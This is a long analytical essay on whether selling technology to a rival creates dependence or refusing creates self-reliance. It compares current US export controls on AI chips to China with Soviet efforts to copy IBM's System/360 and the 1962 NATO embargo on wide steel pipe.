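# Does selling technology to a rival keep it dependent, or does refusing to sell make it self-reliant?

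## The dispute and what each side predicts

A country that leads in a technology can let its firms sell it to a rival or forbid the sale. Western governments faced that choice with the Soviet Union over computers and steel pipe. The United States has faced it with China since October 2022 over the chips used to develop artificial intelligence (AI), and has changed its policy more than once. Nvidia, the American company that is the world's leading designer of these chips, wants to sell them to China, while its critics want Washington to keep blocking the sales.

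The dispute involves two causal claims. The dependence claim is that selling to a rival keeps it reliant on the seller and weakens its own industry. The self-reliance claim is that refusing to sell makes a rival develop working substitutes sooner than it otherwise would. The same people often make both claims, but they are separate, and a case that supports one may be evidence against the other.

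### Controls, chips and computing power

An export control is a government rule that forbids certain sales abroad or requires a licence for them. Some American controls apply to particular goods. In October 2022, the United States banned the sale to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020 (Chris McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Other controls apply to particular buyers. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence, and Washington has added over a thousand Chinese firms to it since 2022 by Paul Triolo's count in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*. A third group of rules applies to factories abroad that use American technology. Washington uses these rules to keep TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, from making advanced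 AI chips for Chinese designers. A licence requirement can be nearly as strict as a ban, because officials can apply it with a presumption of denial.

Most of the chips in dispute are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images on screens, which takes many small calculations at once, and AI models turned out to need the same kind of arithmetic. A model is a very large collection of numbers. A developer trains it by running data through those numbers and repeatedly adjusting them. When a user sends a request, the developer's computers multiply it through the finished numbers, a step called inference. How well a chip does either job depends mainly on how many calculations it performs each second and how quickly it can fetch data from memory.

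Developers wire together tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The performance of each chip times the number of chips gives computing power, the total processing capacity available to train and run models. David Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that more computing power allows larger models, more experiments and wider deployment. McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that the computing power behind a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, doubling about every six months. A developer that adds no new chips therefore falls behind quickly.

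Chinese developers themselves say they are short of computing power. At a meeting at Tsinghua University in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at no more than 20%, because of the gap in computing power, according to congressional testimony from the think tank FDD (2026). The shortage also affects firms that already have a good model. Zhipu AI had to limit new daily sign-ups for its coding product to a fifth of their earlier level when demand overloaded its servers, according to an Asia Society commentary.

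Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks people overstate this. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that China has so much spare electricity that it can make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them, and that most progress in AI has come from better algorithms. Patel replied that there is no threshold, because any extra computing power lets a developer train a somewhat better model and run more copies of it.

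Lock-in is a buyer's difficulty in leaving a supplier because it has built its software, skills and equipment around that supplier. Nvidia's lock-in comes mainly from CUDA, its software platform for programming its chips. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades filling CUDA with libraries of ready-made code, so programmers rarely have to write basic operations themselves. Moving to another firm's chips means reworking that code, learning other tools and often replacing the networking equipment that connects the chips. Huang compares this to x86 and ARM, the processor designs inside most laptops and phones. Customers can leave those designs, but few do because switching takes enormous time and effort.

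### Two causal chains

Supporters of selling argue that it keeps the rival dependent. Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips write their software for CUDA and hire people who know it. After some years, switching would be expensive, so they buy Nvidia again. Every order that goes to Nvidia is also one that does not go to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company whose Ascend AI chips are the main Chinese alternative. With fewer sales, Huawei has less money for research and fewer users to find faults in its software. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argued that American exports cut the revenue of firms like Huawei and so slow their technical progress.

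Reliance then lets the seller threaten to cut off supply when the loss would hurt. This last step is in tension with the earlier ones, because a buyer who foresees the threat has a reason not to become reliant. Triolo, a technology consultant, has given this as a reason for Beijing to turn down American chips. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a discussion of Nvidia's China sales, identified two open questions: how reliant China is willing to become, and whether Washington could ever use that reliance.

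According to the self-reliance argument, Chinese firms that cannot buy Nvidia chips must buy Huawei's Ascend chips, even if they dislike them. Their orders pay for Huawei's research, and their engineers do the tedious work of adapting software to its chips. The state sees a vulnerability and adds money, and skilled workers move into the field. Huang told reporters in May 2025 that the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to go faster (Fortune, 2025). Writing in Tech Policy Press in June 2026, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, describes the result as a Huawei sheltered from foreign competition, with more research, more production capacity and better chips. But the argument also requires that the protected firm can turn money and customers into a product. If it cannot get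 the machines to make good chips, it cannot supply them even to guaranteed customers.

The claim that sales create dependence and the claim that refusal speeds up self-reliance are both reasons to sell, which is probably why people make them together, but either can be true without the other. Suppose China buys Nvidia's chips for ten years while the state keeps paying for Huawei's, then drops Nvidia when Huawei's are good enough. Sales would not have kept China dependent, but a refusal might still have led Huawei to make good chips several years sooner. Patel pointed to Tesla's cars and Apple's phones, which sold well in China without stopping Chinese firms from making their own. Or suppose users do find it hard to leave CUDA, but Chinese factories cannot make a decent replacement for Nvidia's chips at any price. Then sales create dependence, and refusal creates a shortage without leading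 to a substitute. Someone who doubts both claims has the easiest case for refusing, because they expect that selling would not give the seller a hold over the rival and that refusing would not speed the rival up.

Patel asked Huang how two claims could both be true: that Nvidia's chips are so much better that it would beat Huawei if Washington let it compete, and that China would manage just as well without them. Huang answered, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." The claims are logically consistent, because one is about a world with sales and the other about a world without them. But a wider gap between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's both strengthens Nvidia's hold on its customers and makes a refusal to sell more harmful to China, so it is hard for both claims to be fully true at the same time.

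### Who argues what

About half the world's AI researchers are in China, and Huang, who argues for selling, told an audience in October 2025 that it was a mistake not to have them building on American technology. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to nothing. In the interview with Patel, he worries more about markets outside China. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download. If they tune those models for Huawei's chips, he expects buyers in Africa or the Middle East to choose those chips because the free models run best on them.

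Officials in the Trump administration have made the same case more bluntly. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, told Bloomberg Law that sales of lesser chips would weaken Huawei's push for a bigger share of the world market (*Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). Tom's Hardware also reported his warning that Americans would one day regret not having locked in the market while they had it to themselves. Krishnan gave market share as the "very simple" reason to sell (Whitford, 2025, *Sending AI chips to China gives US key market share*).

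None of the advocates of selling proposes to sell China the best chips. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes their policy as a move from a fixed limit to a sliding scale. The 2022 rules did not raise the performance limit over time, so Huawei would have the market above that limit to itself once it could make chips that exceeded it. Under a sliding scale, the limit rises as Huawei's chips improve. By December 2025 Sacks was saying that selling "lagging" chips to take customers from Huawei had been part of the calculation, but that Beijing was rejecting them to support Huawei (interview in Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

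The opposing camp thinks China's dependence on American chips would fade, while the computing power it gained would matter immediately. *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, written by authors from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this case in Just Security in September 2025. It accepts that Nvidia's CUDA software creates lock-in, but argues that a chip is more like a generator than an electricity company. Once the chip is sold, its maker can't control what it powers or switch it off, and the buyer can later add a different one beside it. American AI companies have already moved much of their work off Nvidia's chips without any government telling them to, and Chinese companies have more reason to try. If Washington wants a lasting hold, the article recommends renting out computing power or selling access to American models.

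AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) adds that using American chips does not commit developers to American AI models. Developers used American hardware to train 100 of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, concludes that even older chips help Chinese models compete with American ones.

McGuire quantifies this side's argument by multiplying the performance of each chip, taken from Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps, by estimates of how many each company will make. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027, its output of computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. He traces the problem to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which cannot buy the machines it needs to move past an older manufacturing process.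 In December 2025, the Trump administration cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale to China. The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed for that market. Buying three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Huang rejects the premise. He told Patel that Huawei was already shipping millions of chips and that Chinese factories would not stay at their current level.

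The value of a two- or three-year lead depends on what happens during that time. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) draws on an argument by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman that a short delay to a rival could be decisive if AI far beyond human ability is close, but achieves little if it is distant. The commentary favored selling because AI progress seemed in February 2026 to have levelled off. Events later that year made that premise out of date, but the value of a delay still depends on how soon such AI arrives.

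A third group argues that controls are self-defeating, a view that doesn't depend on sales creating lasting dependence. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage created by the United States enlarges Huawei's market and therefore its investment. It also points out that Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, which would give customers there a reason to build all-Huawei systems if its AI chips came close to Nvidia's. Triolo extends the argument to manufacturing equipment, saying that every Chinese factory that cannot buy foreign equipment becomes a place for Chinese toolmakers to test and improve their own. He also counts retaliation among the harms of controls, above all the licences that Beijing began to require in April 2025 for exports of seven rare earth elements.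 Triolo would lift the controls on memory chips and raise the threshold for "advanced" to the current frontier.

The Asia Society published both Triolo's essay and a reply that draws the opposite conclusion from his evidence. According to the reply, China has sought independence in chips since 2014, so the controls did not create that ambition. On this view, the controls achieved their purpose, which was to make Chinese companies use worse chips during the years when AI was growing fastest.

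ITIF takes a position between these two. Its paper *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* accepts that refusing to sell chips makes China more self-reliant. It argues that Nvidia needs foreign revenue to fund its next generation of chips, and that a ban gives that revenue to Chinese rivals. But ITIF wants strict controls on the machines that make chips, coordinated with Japan and the Netherlands, because it thinks the machines are easier to control than the chips. Its priority is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newest generation of machines that print circuits on chips. Triolo would say that refusing to sell China these machines is how it learns to make them. ITIF's answer is that China may eventually find ways around some of these barriers, but they hold for now.

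All these arguments treat Washington's decision as the one that matters, but *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026), a paper for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from Beijing's. China identified its need for foreign chips as a weakness over a decade ago and has been both buying and building chips since. It recently told data centre operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers, while its AI companies continue to use American chips in other countries. Beijing expects Washington to cut it off eventually, so a pause in the controls does not change its plans. Bresnick concludes that controls are a way to gain time.

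Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) interprets Beijing's intentions in much the same way but draws the opposite lesson, that American firms have lost the Chinese market and further controls would only make them lose customers elsewhere. It cites payment cards as a precedent. In the early 2000s China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments, although its own network, UnionPay, was plainly worse. By the time Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction there, in 2024, UnionPay was as good.

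The positions predict different things, and some of the differences are observable.

| Position | If the United States sells chips | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sell to keep the rival attached | Chinese developers stay with CUDA; Huawei loses orders and improves slowly | Huawei takes the Chinese market, then sells abroad |
| Refuse, because computing power counts now | Chinese models catch up faster, and Nvidia's customers leave once they can | The gap in computing power widens through at least 2027 |
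| Controls defeat themselves | American firms keep revenue, and China has less reason to replace them | Substitutes arrive sooner, and Beijing retaliates |
| Sell chips, refuse machines | Chinese chipmakers lack both customers and the best equipment | Chinese chipmakers gain customers, though poor machines still hold them back |
| Beijing builds regardless | China buys and builds at once | China builds at much the same pace, with less computing power meanwhile |

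### Five questions for any case

To test these predictions on a real embargo, or a real sale, one needs the same facts each time.

1. What did the seller sell, and what did it refuse?
2. What had the buyer already begun?
3. What did the buyer make afterwards?
4. How far behind did it stay?
5. What did each side pay?

Hardly any refusal to sell technology is total. A country under an embargo may still rent or smuggle the technology, or buy an older version.

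Most disagreements are about the second claim, that refusing to sell makes a rival self-reliant. Both claims depend on what would have happened under a different policy, and the closest available evidence is usually what the buyer was doing before the policy began. ITIF, a Washington think tank, puts China's national chip funds at 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 fund was much the largest, but the funds were already growing before the 2022 ban on AI chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase the ban caused. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, calls the drive for self-reliance long-standing and also finds that the controls clearly accelerated it. Both findings can be true, but they don't show how many years the controls saved China.

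The third and fourth questions should be considered together, since a substitute can work well and still be a generation old when it arrives. A country can also make its own substitute and still depend on foreign designs, as the Soviet Union did when it copied IBM's computers. The seller's losses are usually easier to find than the buyer's. Nvidia, for example, reported a loss of $5.5 billion when Washington stopped sales of its H20 chip in April 2025. The buyer's losses include products that it finished late or never started, and few companies publish a figure for those.

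## Soviet computers: copying IBM when few could be bought

The Soviet Union began only a little behind the West in computers. According to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979), the first Soviet computer to store its own program, the MESM, ran in 1951, two years after Britain's first and before any other in continental Europe. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to manufacture a computer in series.

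The Soviet Union then fell behind, years before it tried to copy an American family of computers. Soviet engineers used their machines mostly to solve equations. American firms found a much bigger market in business records, where customers pushed them to make larger memories and better printers. IBM built more than 14,000 of its transistorised 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. The transistorised Soviet M-220 appeared only in late 1964, and factories made perhaps 3,000 machines in about 15 years, counting both the M-220 and its vacuum-tube predecessor. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them, so part of the early lag came from weak demand.

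In the early 1960s Soviet planners, worried by slowing growth and rising numbers of clerks, started wanting computers for record-keeping. They needed a compatible family, a range of small and large models that all run the same programs, so that a railway yard that outgrew a small machine could move to a larger one without rewriting everything. The first Soviet attempt, the Ural-10 series, went into production in 1965. Programmers found it difficult, and its design was poorly suited to data processing. Goodman doubts that factories made more than 1,000 of the machines over at least seven years of production.

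### The decision to follow IBM

IBM introduced its own family of compatible computers, the System/360, at almost the same time, and had built more than 35,000 of them by 1970. The Soviet government decided to make computers that could run the same programs. It called them the Unified System, or ES from the Russian initials, but Western analysts mostly used the nickname Ryad, Russian for "row".

Accounts date the decision differently because it came in stages. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, a journal of the American research institute RAND, reports that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the plan about ten years earlier. Levin, a participant, writes in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that the government adopted its directive in December 1967. The official history gives December 1969, when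 the Soviet Union and five allies signed an agreement to build the machines together. Meanwhile, a different Soviet ministry had started a smaller line that used System/360 instructions. Holland (1969), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 3, No. 6*, called it the first concrete evidence of the new direction. The line's circuits were too poor for real compatibility.

IBM's software was a large part of the reason to copy its machines. A computer obeys a fixed list of elementary instructions, each with its own code. If a second machine obeys the same codes and stores data in the same format, it can run the first machine's programs even if its circuits are quite different. Goodman estimated that IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on System/360 software. Soviet users had to write nearly all their own programs, mostly in the instruction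 codes of one particular machine. CUDA attracts Chinese developers now for much the same reason, except that IBM published a great deal of its software.

Patents did not prevent the Soviets from copying the general architecture of IBM's System/360, because the patents covered only particular circuits. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum argues that Soviet engineers already knew every important feature of the System/360 except the eight-bit byte, the machine's standard unit of data. They adopted the byte so that their machines could exchange information with IBM's.

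The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) gives fear of failure as an even more important reason than software for copying IBM. IBM's design had succeeded, and several other Western manufacturers had adapted it. After the Ural-10, a Soviet official could reasonably have preferred a design that already worked.

The partners chose IBM's architecture over a native Soviet design and a British one. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) reports that some Soviet specialists wanted a native design and strongly opposed copying IBM because they found it degrading. According to Holland (1970), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9*, Poland was making its ODRA computers from designs by Britain's International Computers Limited (ICL) and wanted to continue, and the Soviet Union itself bought four ICL System-4 installations for nearly $5.7 million.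 But East Germany was already copying IBM's System/360 and pressed for it, and East European users had liked the IBM machines they had imported.

Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland joined the Ryad programme reluctantly. They held licences to make Western-style computers that could not run Ryad programs, and Moscow wanted them to scale back their plans for these machines. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) adds that Moscow wanted Eastern Europe to rely less on Western suppliers. Ryad was therefore meant to increase self-reliance from the start, although its designs came from IBM.

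### What the Soviet bloc could and could not buy

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Some trade in computers continued under these controls. A British Elliott 802 reached the Soviet Union in 1959, and by 1973 the country had imported about 200 Western computers. These made up little more than 2% of the roughly 8,500 computers in use there by then.

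Western governments mostly approved sales of small and medium-sized computers and of systems for a specific civilian job. Several East European countries legally bought System/360s in those sizes, along with the software and the right to join SHARE, the main club of IBM users. Time's *Soviet Union* reports that the Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two Univac 1106 computers in 1975, at about $5 million each, for international flight reservations. Intourist, the state travel agency, reportedly signed a contract with IBM for a similar purpose. In the 1970s an American presidential directive, since released by the CIA, lifted export controls on most technology specific to electromechanical peripherals and put China under the same computer rules as the Soviet Union.

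Export controls were stricter on the machinery for making computer parts. CoCom's rules hindered Soviet attempts to buy equipment for making integrated circuits, the chips that were replacing separate transistors, and by 1973 Moscow had failed to buy a complete chip plant. Washington also refused to license two plants worth nearly $50 million for making magnetic tape and disk packs. But the embargo had gaps. France reportedly sold the Soviet Union two complete factories for printed circuit boards, and American firms supplied most of the several dozen precision etching machines the Soviets obtained.

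The Soviet bloc stole or smuggled some of what it could not buy. According to Time, Soviet agents "evidently" took a System/360 out of West Germany in the late 1960s, and the CIA reported secret acquisitions by both the Soviet Union and East Germany. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a chip smuggling operation that ran from 1977 to 1980. But the CIA judged in 1980 that IBM's technical information, some of it openly available, had helped the Ryad engineers more than any machine they took apart. Goodman thought the United States could not effectively withhold the software or its manuals, because thousands of IBM customers around the world already had them.

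In August 1973 the CIA wrote that IBM had "apparently" won the order for computers to manage and automate the Kama truck plant, the largest of its kind in the world. This is evidence that the Soviet Union chose IBM, but it does not show that Washington licensed the sale or that IBM delivered the computers. The order fits the CIA's expectation that Moscow would import large machines for a few urgent projects while building Ryads for everyone else.

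In 1977 the Commerce Department refused to license the sale of the Cyber 76, a much more powerful computer from the American firm Control Data. President Carter had at first favoured the sale, according to Time, but he reconsidered after Defense Department scientists objected. Their objection had some basis, because the American military already used an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data, break codes and analyse the movements of Soviet submarines. Carter also cancelled the sale of a Sperry Univac system to the news agency Tass for the 1980 Moscow Olympics, according to JTA's *Carter takes economic action against the Soviet Union*.

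Western sellers had modest sales at stake. In 1973 the CIA thought the Soviet Union might buy several hundred million dollars' worth of large computers over the next three or four years, plus $100 million to $200 million worth of production equipment and technology. By comparison, IBM had spent about $5 billion developing the System/360.

### How far behind Ryad was

Ryad production began in late 1972, about three years later than planned. The Soviet Union and its allies made an estimated 1,700 machines between 1971 and 1975, 10–15% of the number they had expected, according to the CIA. The table compares Ryad production dates from Goodman and the CIA with those of the closest IBM models.

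| Ryad model | Main producer | Closest IBM model | IBM production | Ryad production | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | Soviet Union | 360/30 | 1965 | 1972 | about 7 |
| ES-1030 | Soviet Union | 360/40 | 1965 | 1972 | about 7 |
| ES-1040 | East Germany | 360/50 | 1965 | by early 1974 | 8–9 |
| ES-1050 | Soviet Union | 360/65 | 1965 | 1976–77 | 11–12 |
| ES-1060 | Soviet Union | 360/75 | 1966–67 | 1977 | 10–11 |

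The gap was wider for the bigger machines, which needed faster circuits. The ES-1050's circuits ran so hot that some of the computers worked barely or not at all for long periods after installation. Its engineers had also mounted the circuits on boards with 12 layers, while American designers of comparable boards typically stopped at four because each extra layer led to more rejects. The CIA suspected that the engineers had read Western literature praising such boards but had not learned that they later proved disappointing.

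The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put first deliveries for the family as a whole seven to eight years behind IBM's, and added about four years to the lag after accounting for quantity, quality and performance for the price. The second generation, modelled on IBM's System/370, also arrived seven to eight years late. In 1980 the CIA had predicted that copying would widen the gap, so that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models from the early 1970s. By 1985 the gap in first deliveries had not yet widened, but the agency still expected the American lead to grow.

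Ordinary users got machines that fell short of their specifications. Typical ES-1020s and ES-1030s had a quarter of the planned memory and ran 15–40% below their intended speed. An ES-1030 cost about $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, against $250,000 for its IBM counterpart. A leading academician estimated in 1967 that the programme would cost 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official rate, nearly three times what IBM spent. These cost comparisons are rough because they depend on the exchange rate. According to Soviet sources, 300,000 people worked on the project, while the whole American computer industry employed about 172,000 in 1972.

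Copying the software saved much less time than the planners had hoped. Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. One reason was that IBM had written its microcode, the smaller steps that carry out each instruction, to suit its own circuits. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so Soviet engineers had to write new microcode that produced the same results. Many application programs also needed more memory than a Ryad had, or were designed for companies organised unlike any Soviet enterprise. The system's messages stayed in English, and operators in some computer centres worked with dictionaries beside them.

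Still, Goodman considered Ryad a real achievement by earlier Soviet standards. Disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters became generally available for the first time, and Soviet users had modern operating systems. He also disliked the common description of the machines as exact copies. Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, had called the family "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360, but a year later Goodman preferred "functional duplication", meaning that the Ryads behaved like IBM's computers but did not contain the same parts.

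### The native machines did no better

If copying IBM caused the lag, computers that Soviet engineers designed themselves should have stayed closer to the frontier. The BESM-6 is the best test case. It shared many features with Britain's Atlas computer but was not a copy, and for years its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet machine in serial production. It was as fast as Control Data's 3600 but much less powerful than the same firm's 6600, which had appeared a year or two before BESM-6 production began in 1965. Factories had built over 150 by 1977, when several American machines were far ahead of it. Slow memory and unreliable storage and printing equipment limited it throughout.

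The Elbrus project was more ambitious. It came from the Moscow institute that had led the early planning for Ryad, which kept designing its own large machines despite the decision to copy IBM. The Elbrus-1 was supposed to share work among up to ten processors. Its organisation resembled that of a 1970 Burroughs computer, but its multiprocessor design went much further. The machines the CIA heard about had only one processor, except for one installation with two. The CIA suspected that the designers had no operating system able to coordinate more.

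The Soviet Union built an estimated five to ten Elbrus machines a year from 1979. Cray, the American supercomputer company, delivered only about seven computers a year, so the gap was in what each machine could do. Cray's first commercial supercomputer came out in 1976. In 1985 the CIA still did not credit the Soviet Union with one. It expected the first to be the Elbrus-2, which had been under discussion since at least 1977 but had not been produced by September 1983. Refusing to sell the Cyber 76 therefore did not lead to a quick Soviet substitute, even though Soviet engineers were already working on large scientific computers.

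The lag was shorter in small computers and microprocessors, at four to six years. Soviet engineers were copying small computers from Digital Equipment Corporation and Hewlett-Packard, and they probably modelled most of their microprocessors on American ones. Both lines were closer to the frontier than supercomputers, the most original Soviet line. Supercomputers are harder to make, so this doesn't prove that copying helped, but it does make it difficult to blame copying for most of the Soviet lag.

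### Parts, planning and repairs

The more convincing explanations start with the factories and suppliers that the native and copied machines shared. Few Soviet integrated circuits were available for Ryad before 1974, and the military took the best of them. When Soviet factories tried to copy a successful series of Texas Instruments chips, they had to alter the circuit to get comparable speeds.

Comparing a Polish computer with a Soviet one gives a rough test of how much the chips mattered. The Polish ES-1032 used the Texas Instruments type of chip, while the Soviet ES-1033 used the Soviet version and some special circuits. Both followed the Ryad architecture and were about equally fast. But Poland finished its model two years earlier, and the machine needed two-thirds of the floor space and not much more than half the power. Better components probably explain a lot of the difference. The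 Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* concludes that only better components can explain it, which is too strong because the two engineering teams also differed.

CoCom's embargo must have contributed to the component problem, since it kept complete chip plants out, but a factory that did get through suggests it was not the only cause. The Soviet Union bought a complete plant from Japan to make plated-wire memory, a rugged type of computer memory, and took it over in Yerevan in December 1976. The plant could make 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. According to the CIA's information, the cause was poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The technology was also becoming obsolete, and the Japanese firm stopped making it in 1976.

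Central planning made it hard to fix problems like these. A computer factory's most important target was usually the number of central processors it made. Managers had less reason to care about disk drives, and still less about whether a machine worked after it left the factory. They also didn't want to exceed the target by much, because this year's output could become next year's quota. Secrecy made things worse. The CIA found that institutes unknowingly duplicated one another's work, and Goodman notes that Moscow's own travel restrictions kept its specialists from learning more abroad.

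Planning can't be the whole explanation, though, because East Germany also had a planned economy and made the best Ryad. Its ES-1040 was somewhat faster than the IBM 360/50 and ran an unmodified IBM operating system. An American manufacturer that examined one reportedly found it highly reliable. East German engineers had spent at least 7,000 working years copying IBM's machine. They had better workshops than their partners and perhaps the best access to Western technology, including help and parts from West German companies.

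Soviet computers were also poorly serviced. Goodman reports that repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan kept its ES-1020 in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated and ran for three hours a day when the norm was fifteen. According to an undated CIA memorandum, new Soviet computers often stood unused for months because nobody at the site could program them. Poor servicing helps explain why Soviet machines achieved so little once they arrived, though it cannot explain why they appeared late. It also kept designers from hearing the complaints and requests that American firms learned from.

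Japanese companies also copied the System/360's architecture, and Goodman calls them the most successful of all who tried. They had competition, demanding customers and good components. Evidently, a country could build a strong industry around an American design.

### Did America's hold come from selling?

The Soviet case is much better evidence about imitation under a partial embargo than about whether sales create dependence, because IBM sold the Soviet Union very few machines. Someone who favours selling technology to rivals could still read it as support for the dependence claim, since the bloc adopted an American standard, retired some of its own computers and then waited to see what IBM would do next. But selling to a rival is supposed to weaken its industry by taking orders away from it, and Soviet and East European factories received nearly all the orders, along with heavy state investment.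 IBM earned little, and Washington gained little leverage because it could not threaten to cut off machines that the bloc was already making for itself.

But even without many sales, access to Western designs and software could have drawn engineers away from native work. The CIA wrote in 1980 that the bloc had committed its future general-purpose computers to IBM's architecture, and expected users to need about seven years to recover what they had invested in equipment and training. Adapting IBM's programs was tedious, and the young programmers who had to do it were poorly motivated. Soviet factories stopped making the Minsk-32, a popular native machine, by the end of 1975. The harm was probably greater in Eastern Europe, where Moscow pressed governments to put Ryad ahead of computers that already suited their customers. Poland's ODRA was a success, but Soviet pressure reduced its chances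 of selling in neighbouring countries.

This reply explains some of what happened, but probably not most of the lag. Ryad made up less than a fifth of the value of Soviet computer output in 1975, though some of the rest was copied too. The Ural-10, the native family that Ryad replaced, was already four or five years behind if one compares it, as Goodman does, with IBM's 1400 series. The gap had been about two years in 1951, so it was growing before the Soviet Union committed to IBM's design. It was seven or eight years with the first Ryads. If planners had given Ryad's money to native designers, those designers would still have needed chips, disk drives and repair services from the same economy.

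The Soviet case only partly supports the claim that refusing to sell makes a rival self-reliant. The bloc developed working substitutes, and *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) argues that changes in Western controls produced corresponding changes in Soviet policy. But Soviet planners wanted computers mainly because their economy was slowing, and they wanted to make them at home for strategic reasons that did not depend on the details of CoCom's list. Dzhermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet technology official, told a press conference that the country was "not interested simply in buying computers", even on credit. If he meant it, freer sales would have brought in more Western machines for important projects without replacing Ryad, but this can't be checked because the West never offered to sell freely.

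IBM did gain leverage over its imitators in one way, by changing its product. It was moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microcode, which outsiders could not copy from a published manual. The Soviet Union tried and failed to get a general licence for the software that ran the System/370. The CIA expected Soviet spies to target IBM itself, because the bloc would need the microcode to keep its computers compatible.

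## Earlier refusals: pipe for the Soviet Union, supercomputers for France and China

CoCom's computer rules lasted for decades and kept changing, so it is hard to compare Soviet computing before and after them. Some shorter refusals have clearer dates. NATO members stopped selling wide steel pipe to the Soviet Union in 1962, and the United States tried to keep turbines from Soviet gas pipelines in 1981 and 1982. The United States also blocked sales of large computers to French nuclear weapons designers from the mid-1960s, and of Intel processors to the builders of China's fastest supercomputer in 2015.

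### Wide pipe for Soviet oil

In December 1958 the Soviet Union and four allies agreed to build the Druzhba ("friendship") pipeline to carry crude oil from the Volga region to refineries in Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The CIA's *Petroleum Pipeline Transport from the USSR to Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia* (1962) estimated that piping the oil would cost 75–80% less than moving it any other way. The main Soviet section needed about 416,000 tons of pipe 40 inches across. No country in the Soviet bloc made pipe that wide until November 1961, when one Soviet mill began limited production.

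Moscow had been buying wide pipe from the West. West German firms delivered 475,000 tons of it between 1959 and 1961, worth over $140 million at the price the CIA assumed. Italian and Swedish firms had orders for another 315,000 tons.

The American delegation to NATO proposed an embargo on steel pipe for the Soviet Union in 1961. According to *What's in a pipe?*, Britain strongly opposed the idea and several other members were lukewarm. NATO members argued about whether steel pipe was a strategic good at all. Stent (2010), in *The pipe embargo*, says the Americans reasoned that refusing even a small amount of trade hurt the Soviet Union, because the United States was richer. Thompson defended the decision more narrowly in *Memorandum by the Ambassador at Large (Thompson)*. He wanted to stop only trade in goods like pipe that had a strong strategic element.

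West Germany had the most to lose. Its government cancelled a $20 million Soviet order, and Time reported that rebels in parliament had gathered enough votes to reverse the decision. According to The Spectator (1963), the governing Christian Democrats then walked out, leaving parliament five members short of a quorum, and the embargo survived. The magazine predicted that the loss of German pipe could only delay the pipeline, because British, Italian and Japanese firms would probably supply the rest.

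The delay was short, and the embargo probably did not cause all of it. NATO's *The Druzhba or "Friendship Pipeline"*, a note by the French delegation from about 1973, says that the line should have opened in 1963 but was not complete until September 1964 because of the embargo. But in June 1962, before the embargo, the CIA had already written that the line would probably not operate until 1964, and it had no evidence that work on the 40-inch section had started. The CIA also reported at the time that a shortage of pipe had held up a gas line from Central Asia to the Urals. The embargo may have delayed Druzhba by several months, but probably not by a full year.

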